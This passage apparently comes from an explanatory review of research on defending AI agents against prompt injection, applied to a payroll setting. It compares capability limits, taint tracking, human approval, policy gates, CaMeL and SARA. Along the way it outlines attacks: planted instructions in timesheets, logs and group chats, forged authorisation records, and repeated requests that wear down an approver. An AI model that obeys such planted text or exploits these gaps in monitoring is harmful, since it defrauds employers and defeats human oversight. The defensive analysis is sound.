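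This result is probably better than a company could achieve. The capabilities matched the scoring rules exactly, so the monitor and the scoring used the same definition of an unauthorised action. A payroll department has to write its own policy and will leave something out. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such gaps by removing rules at random, and measured harm as the average severity of the worst action in each run. With a model that always obeyed the attacker, harm rose from 0.69 under a complete policy to 1.62 with a fifth of the rules missing and 3.21 with two-fifths missing.

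### Simulated approval

The only results for human approval and taint tracking come from simulations. In the next table, the persistent attacker has up to 25 attempts and varies their approach. The compromised model always does what the attacker wants and tries every attack available.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Approvals per harmless task | Success, one attempt | Success, persistent attacker | Success, compromised model |
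|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt warning | 99% | 0 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 98% | 0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 96% | 0 | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 98% | 0 | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Naive argument checks | 96% | 0 | 15% | 85% | 92% |
| Hardened argument checks | 98% | 0 | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| Capabilities | 98% | 0 | 4% | 8% | 23% |
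| Capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 93% | 0 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Capabilities and approval | 97% | 0.31 | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Capabilities, approval and taint | 97% | 0.57 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Hardened checks, approval and taint | 97% | 0.56 | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Allow-list, approval and taint | 98% | 0.57 | 15% | 53% | 75% |
| Approval and taint only | 99% | 0.60 | 18% | 64% | 100% |

The 100% attack success rates for warnings and detectors against a persistent attacker are based on assuming that these defences weaken with every attempt. The larger Qwen model's results contradict this assumption. When Aljumaily and colleagues used that model's measured rates to estimate attack success after ten attempts, the estimate with the detector was still 0%.

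Requiring approval for severe actions prevented no attacks, because the capabilities had already blocked every unauthorised action of that severity. The approver still received about one request for every three harmless tasks. Approval helped only when taint tracking also sent her less severe actions that the monitor couldn't judge, such as writing a report. The attack success rate with a compromised model then fell from 23% to 9%.

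If a payroll office has a good rule against unknown accounts, the approver might use their time better by checking unusual hours and bonuses than by confirming that the rule worked.

Payroll would probably require more approvals than the simulation, where only 40% of harmless runs read outside material. An agent that reads timesheet notes does so in nearly every session, so almost every change it makes would need approval.

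### The formula for the approver

The simulated approver catches a bad request with probability

h = h₀ × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

Here h₀ is her chance of catching a bad request when she is fresh, which Aljumaily and colleagues set at 0.9. L is the average number of harmless requests she receives per task. Each one lowers her attention by 30% of its starting level, to a minimum of 30% of that level. k is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker and any earlier requests in the same run, each of which reduces her chance of catching the next bad request by 7%. She also wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests.

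Suppose she receives one harmless request per task and has already had three requests in this run. With L = 1 and k = 3, the formula puts her chance of stopping a bad fourth request at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.93³, or about 51%. If all four requests in the run were bad, her chance of stopping every one would be about 10% (0.63 × 0.59 × 0.54 × 0.51).

These numbers are not based on measurements of real people. The starting value of 0.9 seems high, given that Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is also doubtful that earlier requests make real approvers less careful, as they do in the simulation. A payroll manager who has just refused three strange payees would probably check the fourth more carefully.

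How much this matters depends on what else protects the system. Aljumaily and colleagues varied how strongly fatigue and repeated requests affected a simulated approver while a compromised model attacked. Average harm was 0.69 with capabilities alone. With capabilities and taint tracking, it ranged from 0.11 with neither effect to 0.39 with both at their strongest. The approver removed between 43% and 84% of the harm left by capabilities alone. An approver who accepted every request would remove none of that harm, but couldn't increase it.

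Without a monitor, the approver failed under every assumption tested. Severe actions got through in 92.6% of runs even when she never tired and repeated requests had no effect on her. If she misses one bad request in ten, an attacker who makes 25 has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²⁵). This failure depends much more on letting the agent keep asking than on the details of the formula.

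A fixed limit on requests reduces how often severe actions get through. When software refused every request after the first in each run, severe actions got through in 17% of runs instead of 100%, and the agent still completed 95% of harmless tasks. Severe actions got through in 37% of runs with a limit of two requests and in 98% with a limit of eight. A payroll system could be stricter and suspend the agent after one refused payee until someone finds out where the request came from.

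Sending the approver fewer requests also helped a little in the simulation. Raising the severity at which every call needs approval from 8 to 10, while keeping the stricter rule for tainted sessions, cut requests by a third and reduced harm from 0.21 to 0.19. The formula assumes that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests, so a rise in harm would have been surprising. But the higher threshold made the system rely more on taint tracking. With hardened argument checks in place of capabilities, and taint tracking switched off to imitate a failure, severe actions rose from 1.7% of runs to 7.7%.

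### Tools that appear only when the task needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, change the agent's list of allowed tools at every step instead of fixing it for the whole task. Their software works out which tools come next on a path to the user's goal and hides the rest. It also hides a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded the necessary authorisation. For example, the agent can't see the tool that transfers funds until a separate confirmation step has recorded `payment_confirmed`.

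They tested this on RiskGate, a simulated set of about 100 tools for email, calendars and files, with a few additions such as bank transfers. It has 182 tasks, and in 80 of them a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They ran each of those 80 with three versions of the attacker's text, for a total of 240 trials per method. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool it needed, so it represents the worst case.

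| Tools the agent can see | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Those it could run at that step | 100% | 75% |
| Those the task needs next | 100% | 25% |
| Those the task needs next, if authorised | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Babu repeated the last two rows with seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. With every model, 25% of attacks succeeded when the software ignored authorisation and none succeeded when the software required it. The models completed every task that needed an authorised risky action under both methods, but requiring authorisation added confirmation steps, which increased the text they used by about 17% on average.

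The seven models' identical results, which would normally be suspicious, follow from the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks had a dangerous shortcut that the weaker method left visible. The test confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, so the results don't show how often such shortcuts occur in real work.

The method can reduce the number of completed tasks if a company sets it up badly. The software scores each path by adding its number of steps to λ times its total risk, and follows the path with the lowest score. A low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. Suppose one path takes a single step with a high-risk tool, and another takes four steps with only low-risk tools. At λ = 0.5 the risky path scores 3 (1 + 0.5 × 4) and the safe path scores 4, so the software chooses the risky path, then stops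 because nobody has authorised the tool. At λ = 2 the risky path scores 9 and the software takes the safe one. In the benchmark, λ = 0.5 reduced completed tasks from 100% to 89% and blocked half of those that needed an authorised risky action. No attack succeeded at either setting.

The record of authorisation is the weak point. When Iyer and Babu allowed planted text to forge it, 25% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as when the software ignored authorisation.

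RiskGate also has loose criteria for authorisation. Reading an email can record the recipient as confirmed, which makes the send tool available once a reply is ready. Iyer and Babu say the record comes from verified details of the message and not from its text, but the agent has still just read whatever the sender wrote. If a payroll company did the same, reading a CV could unlock the tool that creates an employee. The company should instead keep that tool hidden until the personnel system holds a signed offer, which an applicant can't put there.

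### A policy that allows, reviews or blocks

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can handle a user's email, chats and files, on a rented server with working test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The researchers used 169 attacks to try to make it send money, reveal private information, run unsafe code or turn off security settings. Without the new defence, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

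All 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models. OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, so the model could not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other people's. A company that lets staff instruct a payroll agent through a shared chat should check for the same fault.

The defence first screens incoming text for suspicious phrases. It then examines each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. Some rules depend on what has already happened in the session. For example, once the agent has read sensitive data, it needs approval to use a tool that could send data out. This is taint tracking triggered by reading sensitive data rather than untrusted text. Another rule blocks all further calls once the policy has blocked too many.

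The attack success rate with GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues then gave the protected agent ordinary work from a separate benchmark with 123 tasks. The policy held eight of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

In the 0% figure, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as stopped if it went to a reviewer, and they don't separate those attacks from the ones the policy blocked. About 46 attacks had succeeded before. If all of them had gone to an approver who caught 51%, about 23 would still have succeeded, or 13% of the total. The true number could be much lower, but the experiment can't show it because the score didn't include any reviewer's decisions.

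They also wrote seven rules specifically for this test, covering areas such as wallets, firewalls and email, and say the result isn't a general safety claim. The low number of reviews is also hard to generalize, because most of the ordinary work didn't touch anything those rules protected. A payroll agent's ordinary work largely involves sensitive records, so such rules would probably interrupt it more often.

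In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) recommends much the same policy but doesn't test it. His agents investigated faults in cloud systems by reading logs, some of which contained a planted command presented as the official repair. He proposes giving such agents as few tools as possible and asking a person to confirm every change. The agents would be able to read freely but would need approval to write, and they would be blocked from running shell commands or changing access rights.

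Shah tested an instruction not to carry out repairs, with 160 attack trials for each of eight models. The share of trials in which GPT-4o copied the planted command fell from 52.5% to zero. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 86.2% to 30.0%, so for that model the instruction was no substitute for removing the tool. The instruction also tells the agent to stop doing half of its job, and removing the tool would have the same drawback.

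In the same test, Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both detected the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log. A payroll company that tests a filter should therefore put the attack inside a realistic CV or timesheet.

### AgentDojo, CaMeL and later work

Much of this research builds on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that tests agents in four settings, including banking. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, works out the steps from the user's request alone, so outside text can supply values but can't add steps. It also checks each tool call against a policy. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues.

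Later tests found a higher cost. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compares CaMeL with a new method, SARA, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often can't plan its steps until it has read something. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
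|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 15.8% | 65.0% | 16.1% |
| Tool filter | 66.7% | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 0.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 0.1% | 56.0% | 0.2% |

The attack figures cover 3,528 attacks on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn. The tool filter, which limits the agent to tools that suit the task, reduced the number of completed tasks far more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. Preparing a regular pay run is much more predictable than the AgentDyn tasks, so a short list of tools should interfere less with a payroll company's work.

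SARA lets outside text supply details for a task the user has authorised, but not add a new action. It also records where each value first appeared. If an attacker leaves a note asking the agent to pay a certain account, and the agent later finds the same number in a company record, SARA does not treat the second appearance as proof that the account is legitimate. This would be useful in payroll, where a planted account number can look official once someone has copied it into a personnel file.

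The protection depends heavily on checking argument values as well as tools. Without the argument check, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn. The agent's task completion rate also rose by two or three percentage points, because the check sometimes blocks legitimate values.

### A wrong amount for a real employee

The false pressure report got past every monitor because the agent was supposed to write a report, and no rule contained the correct reading. The payroll equivalent is a wrong amount for a real employee. Suppose a worker did 40 hours, and a note in his timesheet leads the agent to enter 46. The agent uses the tool it needs for its job, the employee exists, the company has paid the account before, and 46 hours is a plausible week. An allow-list, an account check and a normal limit on hours would all allow the entry.

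Capabilities don't solve this either. If the payroll manager asks the agent to prepare Friday's run, her request authorises it to enter everyone's hours but doesn't contain the hours. The agent has to get them from timesheets, which contain the false note. Iyer and Babu likewise say their method doesn't prevent wrong values in calls to an authorised tool.

A tool that copies the approved hours itself would prevent this error, but it would not prevent a mistake in the supervisor's approval or a false bonus for which nobody recorded an amount.

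The simulation probably overstates how well the approver can catch problems, because its formula gives her the same chance of noticing a false figure in a routine report as of noticing an obvious theft. A payroll manager may well question a name she has never seen, but six extra hours for an employee she knows will look like an ordinary busy week.
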